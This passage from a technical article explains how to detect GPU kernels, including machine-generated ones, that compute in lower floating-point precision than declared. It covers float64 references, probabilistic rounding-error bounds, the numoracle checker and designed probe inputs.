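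Sometimes a kernel must reproduce another program's rounding. Comparing its output with a float64 reference cannot test this, because the comparison measures accuracy. For example, Liger's maintainers changed one kernel to round an intermediate value the way Hugging Face's model library does. Shi compared the old and new versions with a float64 reference on 80 inputs and found none where the old version failed and the new one passed.

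Some operations have no float64 version. Fast attention kernels, for example, often accept only 16-bit inputs. The tester then has to write the operation out in basic steps, but the code is usually short. Shi's references for the Liger kernels take 10 to 29 lines each, including the precision plan. Shi's longest reference, for an operation in the Mamba2 sequence model, takes 145 lines with its helper functions.

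Float64 also takes more time and memory than FP32. An example in PyTorch's documentation multiplies two 10,240 by 10,240 matrices in float64 to illustrate the precision of TF32. The two matrices and their product occupy 2.5 gigabytes, twice as much as in FP32. At the peak rates quoted earlier for a Rubin GPU, the multiplication takes 65 milliseconds in float64 and 17 in FP32. Consumer GPUs run float64 far more slowly. Shi needed a median of 21 milliseconds to build a reference and check the outputs of kernels that run in 0.09 to 0.17 milliseconds, though this includes computing an error bound for every output. A benchmark can save time by running the reference once for each set of inputs and reusing the result for all submissions.

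A float64 reference can make a correct FP32 kernel look wrong because float64 has a much wider range than FP32. One example from PyTorch is a vector with two entries of 10^20. Its length is 1.41 × 10^20 in float64 but infinite in FP32, because the squares overflow. Testers should set aside inputs that make the trusted implementation overflow.

Float64 is accurate enough for most kernels. Shi recomputed 40 reference outputs on 20 inputs each with 100-digit arithmetic, and the largest discrepancy was 0.003% of the small margin Shi had reserved for float64 rounding. But solving equations with a matrix that is close to having no inverse can give wrong results even in float64, as PyTorch warns.

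### How well the comparison finds faults

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a float64 comparison on 26 small kernels. Sixteen were correct, and the other ten each contained one deliberate bug modelled on mistakes that language models are known to make. Most were written in Triton, a programming language for GPU kernels, and a few were stand-ins that ran on the CPU.

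Sarkar's test drew random input shapes, including awkward sizes such as 3 and 1,025. It ran the reference in float64 on the CPU, rounded the result to FP32 or FP16, and compared it with the kernel's output under a fixed absolute tolerance for each operation and format. On each of five GPU models, from the RTX 3060 to the H100, the test rejected all ten faulty kernels and accepted all sixteen correct ones. An ordinary check at one fixed shape had accepted the faulty kernels.

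None of the ten bugs is a precision downgrade. They include a missing factor of 0.5, a forgotten square root and a matrix product that overwrites its running sum. Such mistakes change many results by large factors, while rounding a number to FP16 changes it by at most 0.05%. An FP32 reference would have exposed most of them too. The choice of input shapes also helped expose the bugs. One faulty softmax failed in 13 of 30 random cases but in none of ten cases with regular sizes.

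The corpus is also too small to establish low error rates. A test that misses 26% of such bugs would catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time, and a test that rejects 17% of correct kernels would accept sixteen out of sixteen about as often. Repeating the same kernels on five GPUs shows that the verdicts don't depend on the hardware, but provides little evidence about other kernels.

The absence of false alarms may also depend on the inputs. Du and colleagues reconstructed Sarkar's input generator from the paper, with magnitudes spanning six powers of ten. With inputs at the top of that range, their test rejected correct kernels 107 times. Their reconstruction may differ from Sarkar's own settings.

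For tasks declared in FP16, rounding the reference, as Sarkar does, also discards information, because the test can no longer measure errors smaller than half the gap between adjacent FP16 numbers. Sarkar plans to compare FP16 outputs with the unrounded float64 values in later work.

Shi provides more direct evidence by replaying precision faults that developers had found and fixed in Liger-Kernel. For each fault, Shi ran the faulty and the corrected version on the same inputs. Shi counted a fault as detected on an input if the faulty version failed and the corrected one passed, and counted any failure of the corrected version as a false alarm. Shi had tuned the tolerances beforehand on correct runs with normally distributed inputs.

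| Fault | Inputs | With a PyTorch reference in the declared precision | With a float64 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a matrix product kept in the input precision before a loss function | 200 | 1 detected, 101 false alarms | 65 detected, 82 false alarms |
| LayerNorm saves row statistics in the input precision | 40 | 35 detected, 5 false alarms | 40 detected, 0 false alarms |
| Cross-entropy gradient computed after an early low-precision store | 80 | 46 detected, 3 false alarms | 39 detected, 1 false alarm |
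| RMSNorm converts to FP32 in different places from the reference | 160 | 152 detected, 8 false alarms | 91 detected, 16 false alarms |

The float64 reference helped greatly with the matrix product and removed every error for LayerNorm, but it detected the other two faults less often than the PyTorch reference did. For RMSNorm, this may be because the PyTorch reference shares the corrected kernel's rounding steps.

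The poor result for the matrix product comes largely from the tolerance. When Shi chose the tolerance knowing the fault, the float64 comparison detected the fault on 129 of the 200 inputs without a false alarm. A tester who doesn't know the fault cannot choose a tolerance this way. Across correct Liger kernels, tolerances tuned in advance rejected 18.0% of runs with a float64 reference and 19.9% with a PyTorch reference. A more accurate reference therefore does little to keep a fixed tolerance from rejecting correct kernels. Neither Sarkar nor Shi measured how well the error ratio performs.

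### Two problems on which FP32 itself fails

A tester can also compare a benchmark's official FP32 reference with a float64 version of it before judging any kernel. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench problems whose reference fails this comparison under the benchmark's tolerance of 10^-2. Both are among the 50 problems that consist of a whole neural network.

The first, Mamba2ReturnY, applies the exponential function to running totals of random parameters, and its outputs reach 10^20. An absolute error in the argument of an exponential becomes a relative error in the result, so an argument that is off by 0.01 changes the result by about 1%. The FP32 output violates the tolerance at 352 positions.

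The second, UNetSoftmax, feeds softmax output into batch normalization, which divides values by their spread and so magnifies small errors when the spread is small. Its FP32 output differs from the float64 result by up to 0.74, and the difference exceeds the tolerance at 9,379 positions. Du and colleagues' CUDA version had failed the official check on this problem, even though its output was closer to the FP32 reference than the FP32 reference was to the float64 result.

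Du and colleagues conclude that no FP32 kernel can be judged on these two problems, but a better algorithm might still come close to the float64 result. The developers of the original Mamba code call this step "unstable", which suggests they know a more careful way to compute it. However, a more accurate kernel could fail against the official FP32 output, while a kernel that follows the official program would fail against float64. The error ratio helps little, because once FP32 errors are about as large as the outputs, a shorter format cannot produce a much larger ratio.

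*KernelBench-Verified* filters out only infinite and invalid outputs, so it kept both problems, and it added hidden tests for them. Comparing the official reference with a float64 version would have identified both problems before any model was scored.

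## Computing how much rounding error the declared precision allows

A tester can calculate the largest rounding error that any order of addition could cause at the declared precision, instead of comparing the kernel's error with a trusted implementation's. If an output differs from the float64 reference by more than this, the kernel either uses lower precision than declared or contains some other bug.

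### Two bounds for a dot product

In a dot product of n terms, each product x_i y_i goes through at most n roundings: one in the multiplication and up to n − 1 in the additions. Each changes the value by at most the unit roundoff u, relative to its size. Even if every rounding moves the result in the same direction, the error stays within the worst-case bound

|computed − exact| ≤ γ_n × Σ|x_i y_i|, where γ_n = nu / (1 − nu)

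When n·u is small, the bound is close to n·u·Σ|x_i y_i|. It holds for every order of addition, provided that n·u is below 1 and nothing overflows or underflows. It uses the absolute values of the terms because positive and negative terms can cancel in the result while their rounding errors remain.

Rounding errors usually differ in sign and partly cancel. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, model them as independent random numbers that average zero. They prove that under this model roughly λ√n·u can replace γ_n. The tester chooses λ, and the bound fails with probability at most about 2n × exp(−λ²/2). With λ = 6 and 4,096 terms, this limit is about 1 in 8,000. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, also derive bounds that grow with √n, one of them without assuming independence.

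For the earlier dot product of 4,096 terms with inputs between 0 and 1, Σ|x_i y_i| is about 1,024. The bounds are then:

| Precision plan | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound, λ = 6 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.0009 |
| Inputs rounded to FP16, the rest in FP32 | 1.25 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| Running sum in FP16 | none, because nu = 2 | 212 | about 75 |

The middle row needs an extra term for rounding the inputs. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) gives one bound for tensor cores when the inputs are already in the short format and another when the program must round them first. Rounding both inputs to FP16 changes their product by up to about 2^-10 of its size, which adds 1 to the worst-case bound here.

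The probabilistic limit for an FP16 sum is about 9,000 times the limit for an FP32 sum, so an FP16 accumulator is easy to detect. Its error of 75 is about 3,000 times the FP32 limit. Rounded inputs are much harder to detect because their typical error of 0.006 is a quarter of the FP32 limit, so a single output usually passes.

Rounded inputs are easier to detect in shorter sums. For positive terms, the limit grows as n^1.5, while the error from rounded inputs grows as √n. At 256 terms, the limit is about 0.0004 and the typical error from FP16 inputs is 0.0014, so most outputs exceed the limit. The typical error equals the limit at about 1,000 terms.

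A larger matrix has more outputs to check, but λ must also rise to keep false alarms rare. For a 4,096 by 4,096 product, λ has to be about 8 to keep the chance of any false alarm near one in a million. The limit for positive inputs is then 0.031. If the kernel rounds its inputs to FP16, on average fewer than one of the 17 million outputs exceeds that limit. With normally distributed inputs of both signs, a few hundred outputs exceed their limit, which is enough to detect the reduced precision.

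Even in that second case the limit is loose, at about 1,000 times the typical error of a compliant FP32 loop. The reason, which Higham and Mary give in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, is that when the terms average zero, the running sum and its rounding errors stay small. The error relative to Σ|x_i y_i| is then about the size of u, whatever the length of the sum. A tester who draws the inputs knows whether they average zero and could use a tighter limit if they do.

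The probabilistic bound is usually larger than the actual error. In 5,000 FP32 runs with random vectors, Higham and Mary found that it held with λ = 1 in all but one. They also found two cases where it fails. The first is very long sums of positive numbers, where small terms round away, as with the earlier BF16 accumulator, and the errors no longer average zero. This starts at about a million terms in FP32 and ten thousand in FP16. The second is constant vectors, where the same rounding error repeats for long stretches, so a test with constant inputs could wrongly flag correct FP32 code.

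Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, measured how much room such bounds leave for deliberate changes. Their system checks, one operation at a time, neural networks that someone else runs. They simulated an attacker who shifts each operation's output within its bound to change the model's prediction. On the language model BERT-large, 15% to 59% of attacks succeeded under worst-case bounds, depending on the target, and none succeeded under probabilistic bounds with λ = 4. On Qwen3-8B, up to 13% succeeded under the worst-case bounds and up to 2.4% under the probabilistic ones. In transformers, the differences Yao and colleagues measured between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

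A simple formula can already detect shortened accumulators. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels, and a Native Blackwell Backward* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) allows an error of about 4ε√N times the scale of the data, where ε is the precision of the format and N is the length of the sum. Another of the paper's tests gives a kernel FP16 inputs and checks whether it keeps an FP32 running total. Of the machine-written kernels to which this test applied, 13.8% failed. Shah and Shrestha concede that the test's threshold is debatable, so not every failure proves that the accumulator was shortened. An FP16 accumulator crosses the threshold only in sums of at least 2,048 terms.

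### How numoracle extends the bounds to whole kernels

Most kernels do more than add up products. A normalization kernel squares its inputs, sums the squares, divides, takes a root and multiplies, and the error of each step affects the next. In October 2026 Shi presented numoracle, a tool that calculates an error bound for every output of such a kernel. It works as follows:

1. The tester writes a reference program, much like ordinary PyTorch code, and adds the precision plan to it.
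2. numoracle runs the program in float64 on the kernel's inputs. For every number it also stores how far a correct kernel's value could be from the float64 value.
3. At each operation it updates these possible errors.
4. It calculates a bound for each output and compares the kernel's output with it.
5. If the plan rounds the output to a declared format, it also checks that the stored number is one that correct rounding could produce.

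The possible error has two parts. One part holds errors that may all point the same way, such as the inaccuracy of a fast exponential function. The other holds ordinary rounding errors, which Shi assumes to average zero. The rules for updating them are extensions of the dot-product bounds:

- A rounding adds an error of up to u times the size of the number.
- A sum of n numbers combines their errors and adds one for each addition, of up to about u times the sum of the absolute terms. The addition errors average zero, so together they grow with √n.
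- A product scales the error of each factor by the size of the other.
- A function such as the exponential scales the error by its slope and adds the known inaccuracy of the GPU's version.

The error allowance must account for broadcasting, which copies one number and its rounding error to many positions. Suppose a kernel stores 1 + 3 × 2^-9 in BF16, multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds the results. BF16 rounds the number up by 2^-9, so the sum is too large by exactly 8. A calculation that treated the 4,096 errors as independent would allow an error of only 1.42 and reject the correct kernel. numoracle records that all the errors come from one rounding and allows an error of 17.1.

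For each output, the bound is the first part of the error plus λ times the combined size of the second. numoracle sets λ from the number of outputs so that, if its assumptions hold, the chance of a false alarm anywhere in one kernel call is at most one in a million. For a million outputs, λ is about 7.7.

The check on the stored number can find errors smaller than one step of the output format. Suppose the exact result is 1.905 and the plan declares a BF16 output. The neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1.8984 and 1.9063, so a kernel that computes accurately in FP32 must return 1.9063. A kernel that cuts off the extra digits returns 1.8984, an error of 0.0066. This is within the error bound, which has to allow about u × 1.905 = 0.0074 for the final rounding. The check on the stored number calculates the range of values a correct kernel could have before the final rounding and rounds both ends to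 BF16. Here both ends become 1.9063, so 1.8984 fails.

### False alarms and detected faults

Shi tested numoracle on 13 Triton operators from the libraries Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM. Each ran in BF16, FP16 and FP32 on two GPUs, an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell and an A100. numoracle raised no false alarm in 33,960 runs on each GPU. Of these, 3,960 used the original kernels and 30,000 used variants that do the same arithmetic with, for example, different block sizes or orders of addition. Many runs share the same inputs and kernels, so they cannot confirm a false-alarm rate as low as one in a million.

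To measure detection, Shi made 124 mutants whose output differed from the correct kernel's on at least some inputs. On the RTX PRO 6000, numoracle detected 116 of them, while four sets of fixed tolerances detected between 59 and 83. KernelBench's original tolerance of 10^-2 detected 76. The best of the four, a formula proposed for AMD's kernel library, sets the tolerance from the formats and the length of the sum, but it also rejected 97% of the correct vLLM runs. On Liger's kernels, tolerances tuned on earlier correct runs detected no more than 31 of 53 mutants with at most 1% false alarms, while numoracle detected 50.

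About half of the mutants are precision downgrades:

| Change to the correct kernel | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Rounds an intermediate value to the input format | 28 |
| Applies a constant or scale in low precision | 21 |
| Shortens an FP32 accumulator | 9 |
| Omits the conversion to FP32 after loading | 5 |

Shi gives no complete results by class, but the descriptions of the eight mutants that numoracle missed show that it detected between 60 and 62 of the 63 downgrades. Three of the eight put a small safety constant in the wrong place and two truncate the output instead of rounding it, so these five aren't downgrades. One adds a rounding to Liger's loss function and is clearly a downgrade. The descriptions don't identify the class of the other two. One of those two was closer to the float64 result than the correct kernel was, so an accuracy test should not reject it.

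These results mostly concern tasks declared in 16-bit formats. Rounding to the input format and omitting a conversion to FP32 have no effect if the inputs are already FP32. numoracle flagged 43% of the FP32 runs of Liger's mutants, compared with 85% in BF16 and 83% in FP16. About 2,900 FP32 runs went unflagged, but across all three formats numoracle missed only 754 runs in which the mutant changed the output. The mutant therefore left the output unchanged in at least 70% of the unflagged FP32 runs. This must account for most of the gap between formats, although Shi attributes the gap to generous allowances for Triton's fast mathematical functions.

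The evaluation thus provides little evidence about whether numoracle detects a switch from FP32 to FP16 or TF32, so the estimates here rely on the formulas. For the sigmoid of 2, numoracle allows an FP32 kernel a relative error of about 2^-20. Rounding the result to FP16 can cause an error 512 times as large, so numoracle should detect it easily. Rounding the inputs of a long matrix product is much harder to detect, as the dot-product bounds showed.

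On the precision faults that developers had corrected in Liger, numoracle performed better than the fixed float64 tolerance and never rejected a corrected kernel. It detected the faulty matrix product on 128 of 200 inputs, about twice as many as the fixed tolerance. It detected the LayerNorm fault on all 40 inputs, the cross-entropy fault on 49 of 80 and the RMSNorm fault on 149 of 160.

### What the bounds assume about the hardware

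The √n growth depends on rounding to nearest, but tensor cores add differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the arithmetic of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, whose tensor cores add products in groups, shifting them to a common exponent and cutting off digits that no longer fit. With positive terms, every cut makes the sum smaller, so the errors grow in proportion to n rather than √n. numoracle therefore allows the worst-case error for these additions.

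For a dot product of 4,096 positive terms on tensor cores with FP16 inputs and an FP32 accumulator, this allowance is 0.56 on the RTX PRO 6000 and 0.63 on the A100, compared with about 0.03 for ordinary FP32 additions. A true FP16 accumulator still fails by a wide margin. But a kernel could violate the plan by splitting the sum into four parts and storing each partial sum in FP16. Each partial sum is near 256, where rounding to FP16 adds an error of at most 0.125. The four errors total at most 0.5, so the kernel would probably pass.

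The allowance also has to match the GPU. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that the A100 keeps one more bit than the older V100 when it aligns numbers, and adds eight products at a time for FP16 and BF16 but four for TF32. Shi runs a calibration of less than a minute on each new GPU or compiler version. It compares the mathematical functions with float64 results on about four million inputs and estimates how many products the tensor core adds at once. Such tests can miss rare cases. On the A100, one large product among many tiny ones caused errors up to 1.97 times an earlier version of the allowance, so Shi widened it.

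Wider allowances let more faults go undetected. Shi detected the faulty Liger matrix product on 128 inputs with the RTX PRO 6000 but only 86 with the A100, whose smaller groups require more truncations and therefore a wider allowance. The number format had a larger effect. On the RTX PRO 6000, numoracle detected the fault on 114 of 120 BF16 inputs but only 14 of 80 FP16 inputs. An extra rounding to FP16 causes a smaller error than one to BF16, so the error more often fits within the allowance.

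For structured inputs such as constant vectors, numoracle has a mode that uses worst-case bounds throughout instead of assuming that rounding errors average to zero. This would raise the limit for the FP32 dot product from about 0.03 to 0.25. On Liger's mutants, the detection rate for runs with changed outputs was 3.7 percentage points lower in this mode.

numoracle can also return no verdict. Shi ran 17,016 further tests per GPU with unusual inputs, such as very large or very small numbers. It raised no false alarm, but the final version couldn't certify the result in 634 cases because the possible error reached beyond FP16's range.

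### Writing the plan and running the check

An incorrect plan produces incorrect verdicts. During development, one of Shi's plans treated a BF16 product as FP32 and caused false alarms until an audit found the mistake. A plan that lists too many roundings lets faults go undetected.

For library kernels, Shi could adapt each plan to the roundings that the kernel's developers intended. For a kernel written by an agent, the plan has to be based on the task, because a plan copied from a downgraded kernel would allow the downgrade. A benchmark like KernelBench would need 250 plans, one for each task, but each plan could be reused for every submission to that task.

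KernelBench also allows agents to change the algorithm, while a plan leaves only the order of operations open. Suppose the plan calculates a variance by subtracting the mean from each number and averaging the squared differences. A kernel might instead subtract the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. For numbers near 1,000 with a variance of 1, this means subtracting two values near a million, and in FP32 the result can be off by several percent. numoracle would reject the kernel even though it did all its arithmetic in FP32. It may be reasonable to reject the kernel for inaccuracy, but not to call it a precision downgrade.

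Checking all outputs of Liger's kernels took a median of 83 times the kernel's run time on the RTX PRO 6000 and 80 times on the A100. On the faster GPU, the check took 5 to 14 milliseconds per call, plus a median of 11 milliseconds to calculate the reference. This is short enough for a benchmark that checks each submission on a handful of inputs. Memory could be a tighter limit for large tasks, because numoracle stores at least four float64 numbers for each FP32 number.

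### The limit on what one run can reveal

A faulty kernel sometimes returns an output that a correct kernel could also have produced. Shi points out that a test that accepts every correct output must then accept the faulty kernel on that input, however tight its bounds are. numoracle's usual bounds exclude extremely unlikely correct outputs, so they can reject a few such kernels, but with a small risk of false alarms. Pooling evidence from many runs could reveal smaller effects, though correct kernels can have consistent biases too.

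More detailed outputs or different inputs can make faults easier to detect. Two faults in a cross-entropy kernel were invisible in the average loss, but numoracle detected both when the kernel returned a separate loss for each row. The three misplaced safety constants changed typical results by about one part in a million, which is far too little to notice in BF16. On rows of numbers close to zero, they changed the results by orders of magnitude, and numoracle detected them every time.

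Checking outputs can't detect a kernel that reaches FP32 accuracy without using FP32 arithmetic. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) describes a method for emulating FP32 matrix products with the FP16 units of Ascend processors. For sums of 15 or more terms, the method's worst-case error bound is less than twice the ordinary FP32 bound, and the two become almost equal as the sums get longer. Such a kernel should pass if the task requires only FP32 accuracy, but if the task requires FP32 operations, someone has to read the code to confirm that the kernel uses them.

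A real downgrade can also leave the output unchanged for some inputs. If every input is exactly representable in FP16, rounding the inputs to FP16 doesn't change them, so a kernel that rounds them but keeps an FP32 accumulator can return exactly the same output as a compliant kernel.

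## Inputs whose results depend on the low-order bits

A tester can choose inputs whose low-order bits determine the result, rather than inputs that a shorter format leaves unchanged. Such a *probe input* gives visibly different outputs in different formats. The best probes have only one correct FP32 result, so the tester can check the output without a tolerance.

### Probes that identify the format

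The simplest probe multiplies a matrix of test values by the identity matrix. Each output is one test value times 1, plus zeros. FP32 arithmetic computes this without rounding in any order of addition, so the output must equal the test value exactly. If the kernel passes the value through a shorter format at any point, the output loses the digits that don't fit.

Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are 2^-23 apart in FP32, 2^-10 in TF32 and FP16, and 2^-7 in BF16. The value 1 + 2^-12 therefore survives in FP32 and becomes 1 in the other three. Four more values separate the shorter formats:

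| Shortest format the value passes through | 1 + 2^-12 | 1 + 2^-9 | 1 + 2^-5 | 1 + 2^-3 | 2^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| TF32 | 1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| FP16 | 1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | infinity |
| BF16 | 1 | 1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | unchanged | overflows |
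| FP8 E5M2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | overflows |

Each format produces a different row of results, so five values are enough to identify it. A pattern that matches no row suggests that the kernel uses more than one format. For example, a kernel that loses 2^-9 and overflows at 2^17 may use BF16 in one place and FP16 in another.

The value 2^17 needs a separate run because FP16 converts it to infinity, and multiplying infinity by the identity matrix's zeros fills the rest of that output row with NaN. Some conversions instead clip large values to the format's maximum, so a result of 65,504 also indicates FP16.

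The tester should put the test values into each operand in turn, since a kernel may round only one of them. To copy input values to the output, the tester can set a linear layer's weight matrix to the identity or use a convolution filter with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A kernel that uses precision emulation returns 1 + 2^-12 intact, because it keeps the 2^-12 lost in rounding in a second low-precision number.

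The identity probe doesn't show whether a kernel rounded its inputs or its output, because either turns 1 + 2^-12 into 1. To separate the two, the tester can use inputs that fit the short format but have a product that doesn't. Fasi, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, used 1 − 2^-11, which FP16 holds exactly, although it cannot hold the square, 1 − 2^-10 + 2^-22. They added four such squares on a V100 tensor core and got the exact sum, so the hardware doesn't round the products to FP16. If a kernel returns this sum exactly but loses the 2^-12 in the identity probe, it rounds its inputs and keeps its products and output in a longer format.

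Another input, 1 + 3 × 2^-12, shows whether the kernel rounds its inputs to TF32 or truncates them. Rounding gives 1 + 2^-10, while truncation gives 1. In long sums of positive numbers, truncation causes a much larger error than rounding, as the earlier dot product showed.

Random values can replace hand-picked ones. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) describes a test in which each matrix has one normally distributed random element and zeros elsewhere. The output is then a single product, so comparing it with an FP32 result from the CPU measures the error of the multiplication alone. Random values measure how much accuracy the hardware loses, but the powers of two identify the format more directly.

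### Probes for the accumulator

Every format represents 1 exactly, so a dot product of two vectors of ones tests only the running sum. The sum stops growing at 256 in BF16, as in the earlier example, at 2,048 in FP16, and at 2^24 (about 16.8 million) in FP32. With 4,096 terms, a plain loop returns 4,096 in FP32, 2,048 in FP16 and 256 in BF16.

Many kernels don't add terms one at a time, which can hide a low-precision accumulator. If a kernel sums 4,096 ones in blocks of 64 and then adds the 64 partial sums, every intermediate value is either an integer up to 64 or a multiple of 64 up to 4,096. Even BF16 can hold these values exactly, so the kernel returns the correct answer. Similarly, if a tensor core adds eight products exactly before it updates an FP16 running sum, the sum stalls at 16,384 instead of 2,048, and the test with 4,096 terms would miss the low-precision accumulator.

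A probe with only three nonzero products avoids most of this problem. The products are 8,192, 1 and −8,192, placed at random among zeros. The tester can build them from the factors 128 and 64, which fit all the formats in the table. FP32 returns exactly 1 in any order. In FP16 or BF16, the 1 is lost if the kernel adds it to either large number, and the result is 0. The 1 survives only if the kernel adds the two large numbers together first. If the kernel adds one product at a time, this happens for a third of random placements, whatever order it adds them in. The probability that twenty independent placements all miss an FP16 or BF16 accumulator is about 3 in 10 billion. Rounding the output has no effect, because every format can hold 1.

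The earlier kernel that splits a sum into four parts and stores each partial sum in FP16 could pass numoracle's error bound, but the probe exposes it too. The kernel loses the 1 whenever the two large numbers fall into different parts and the 1 is in the same part as one of them, which happens in three of eight random placements.

Tasks with FP8 inputs need a larger number, 16,384 instead of 8,192. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, the H100's native FP8 units keep only 13 binary digits after the point when they align products for addition, while the B200's keep 25. Preserving the 1 next to 16,384 requires 14 digits, so on an H100 the 1 is lost in most placements even though the output type is FP32. The H100 also has an older instruction that converts FP8 inputs to FP16 and uses the FP16 units, which keep 25 digits, so two kernels with the same declared types can produce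 different results on this probe.

Another probe tests whether a kernel uses tensor cores. Fasi and colleagues added 2 and 3 × 2^-24 on a V100. Ordinary FP32 arithmetic rounds the sum up to 2 + 2^-22, but the tensor core returned 2. With both signs reversed it returned −2, so it truncates instead of rounding to nearest. *Accurate Models* reports the same behaviour for FP32 results from 16-bit or TF32 inputs on every later NVIDIA GPU it covers, up to the B200. The two numbers should be adjacent in the sum, because some kernels use ordinary additions to combine tensor-core results. A result of 2 suggests that the kernel uses tensor cores, but the identity probe is still needed to establish whether the inputs lost digits.

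### Programs that discover a machine's arithmetic

The sum of ones resembles one of the oldest tests of this kind. In 1972, Michael Malcolm published short routines that find a computer's number base and precision by calculation alone. The main loop doubles a number until adding 1 to it and then subtracting the original number no longer gives 1. On a binary machine that rounds to nearest with p significant bits, the loop stops at 2^p.

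In the 1980s, when computer makers used many incompatible kinds of arithmetic, William Kahan's program *Paranoia* ran a long series of such tests and diagnosed a machine's faults. Later researchers adapted it to new hardware. *Accurate Models* reports that Hillesland and Lastra's GPU version found graphics chips whose basic operations were less accurate than correct rounding requires. Tan, Boland and Constantinides wrote a version for programmable chips and found that Altera's devices sometimes failed to round division to the nearest number.

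Fasi and colleagues modelled their tests on Paranoia because NVIDIA had not specified the order of addition, the rounding or the treatment of very small numbers on tensor cores. In one test they added 1 and four copies of 2^-24 on a V100. The result was 1 in all five arrangements, although adding the four small numbers first would have given the exact sum, 1 + 2^-22. The unit therefore aligns all terms with the largest before adding them. As a result, a smaller input can give a larger output. If the first term is 1 − 2^-24 instead of 1, the result is 1 + 2^-23.

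Designed probes can only test behaviour that their designer thought of, so *Accurate Models* combines them with random testing. It builds a software model of each tensor core from the probes and compares the model with the GPU on up to 10 million random inputs. Any mismatch leads to a corrected model and a new probe. On the V100, this revealed that the result can depend on a product's factors as well as its value. Adding two copies of 2^-23 to 2.25 gives 2.25 + 2^-22 if the 2.25 comes from 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 if it comes from 1 × 2.25. A tester of generated kernels can also combine designed probes with random inputs.

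### Why signed inputs expose what positive ones hide

Ordinary random inputs also detect reduced precision better if they have both signs. In the earlier dot product of 4,096 terms, FP16 inputs passed easily at a tolerance of 10^-4 when all the numbers were between 0 and 1. Giving the same numbers random signs leaves the rounding errors as large as before, but the terms partly cancel, so the result shrinks from about 1,024 to about 21. The relative part of the allowed error shrinks in proportion.

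Normally distributed inputs have a similar effect. The earlier calculation gave a typical error of 0.019 when the kernel rounds these inputs to FP16. The result typically has a magnitude of about 64, so the allowance is 0.0001 + 0.0064 = 0.0065.

| Inputs | Typical size of the result | Typical error from FP16 inputs | Allowance at 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 1,024 | 0.0056 | 0.10 |
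| The same with random signs | 21 | 0.0056 | 0.0022 |
| Normally distributed | 64 | 0.019 | 0.0065 |

With normally distributed inputs, about 80% of the downgraded kernel's outputs fail. Nearly 1% fail even at a tolerance of 10^-2, because some results cancel almost to zero, where the relative tolerance adds almost nothing to the absolute tolerance of 0.01.

The stricter tolerance also causes correct code to fail. A plain FP32 loop has a typical error of 0.00007 on these inputs, but about one output in 10,000 is close enough to zero to fail at 10^-4, so a large matrix would contain many failures. At 10^-2 the FP32 loop should have none. For this task, signed inputs with the looser tolerance separate the two kernels better than positive inputs with the stricter one. A tester who keeps 10^-4 can compare the share of failing outputs instead of requiring every output to pass.

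Cancellation probes make the result consist entirely of low-order digits. For example, a row of the first matrix holds 1,024.25 and 1,024, and the matching column of the second holds 1 and −1. FP32 returns exactly 0.25. FP16, TF32 and BF16 all round 1,024.25 to 1,024 and return 0. The error of 0.25 far exceeds the 0.0125 allowed at a tolerance of 10^-2, so even KernelBench's original check would catch it. The probe's values must be exact in FP32. Shi points out that a correct kernel's relative error has no upper limit when terms cancel, so cancellation among arbitrary values can make correct code look wrong.

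### Rescaling by powers of two

Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent. A tester can therefore multiply a column of the first matrix by 2^30 and the matching row of the second by 2^-30 without changing any of the products. A deterministic FP32 kernel must return the same bits as before. TF32 and BF16 kernels also return the same bits, because they have FP32's exponent range. In FP16, the scaled-up numbers become infinite and the scaled-down ones become zero.

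A kernel could avoid the overflow by first scaling each matrix into FP16's range. The tester should therefore mix large and small numbers within each row. If a row contains both 2^30 and 2^-30, no single scale factor can fit both into FP16. Scaling the large number to fit rounds the small one to zero, so the small number's product with a large number in the other matrix also becomes zero.

Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS*, developed tests of this kind for the BLAS, the standard set of basic matrix routines. They assign a grade according to the error bound that a matrix product satisfies:

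- **A:** the error of each output is at most about n × u × Σ|x_i y_i|, the bound for ordinary dot products of n terms.
- **B:** the bound uses the largest number in the row and the largest in the column instead of the individual products.
- **C:** the bound uses only the largest numbers in the two matrices.

Lower grades allow more error in outputs that consist of small numbers. Demmel and colleagues measure each error in units of u × Σ|x_i y_i|. In these units, grade A requires an error below n. They ran two tests on 32 by 32 matrices in FP64. In the first, the numbers range from 2^-1000 to 2^1000 and are arranged so that large numbers multiply small ones. In the second, the numbers range from 2^-500 to 2^500, and the test also shifts and shuffles the rows and columns.

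| Implementation | First test | With shifting and shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FP64 loop | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| FP64 emulated with 8-bit integers (Ozaki I) | 9 × 10^15 | 9 × 10^15 |
| Ozaki I with rescaled inputs | 0.03 | 9 × 10^15 |

The rescaled version passes the first test because it makes each column of one matrix about as large as the matching row of the other, which undoes the tester's scaling. Shifting and shuffling give all the rows and columns similar sizes, leaving nothing to rescale. The emulated version also earned an A when the inputs had a normal range, so only the wide range revealed the difference. Five production libraries, including NVIDIA's cuBLAS, earned an A at every size and range tested.

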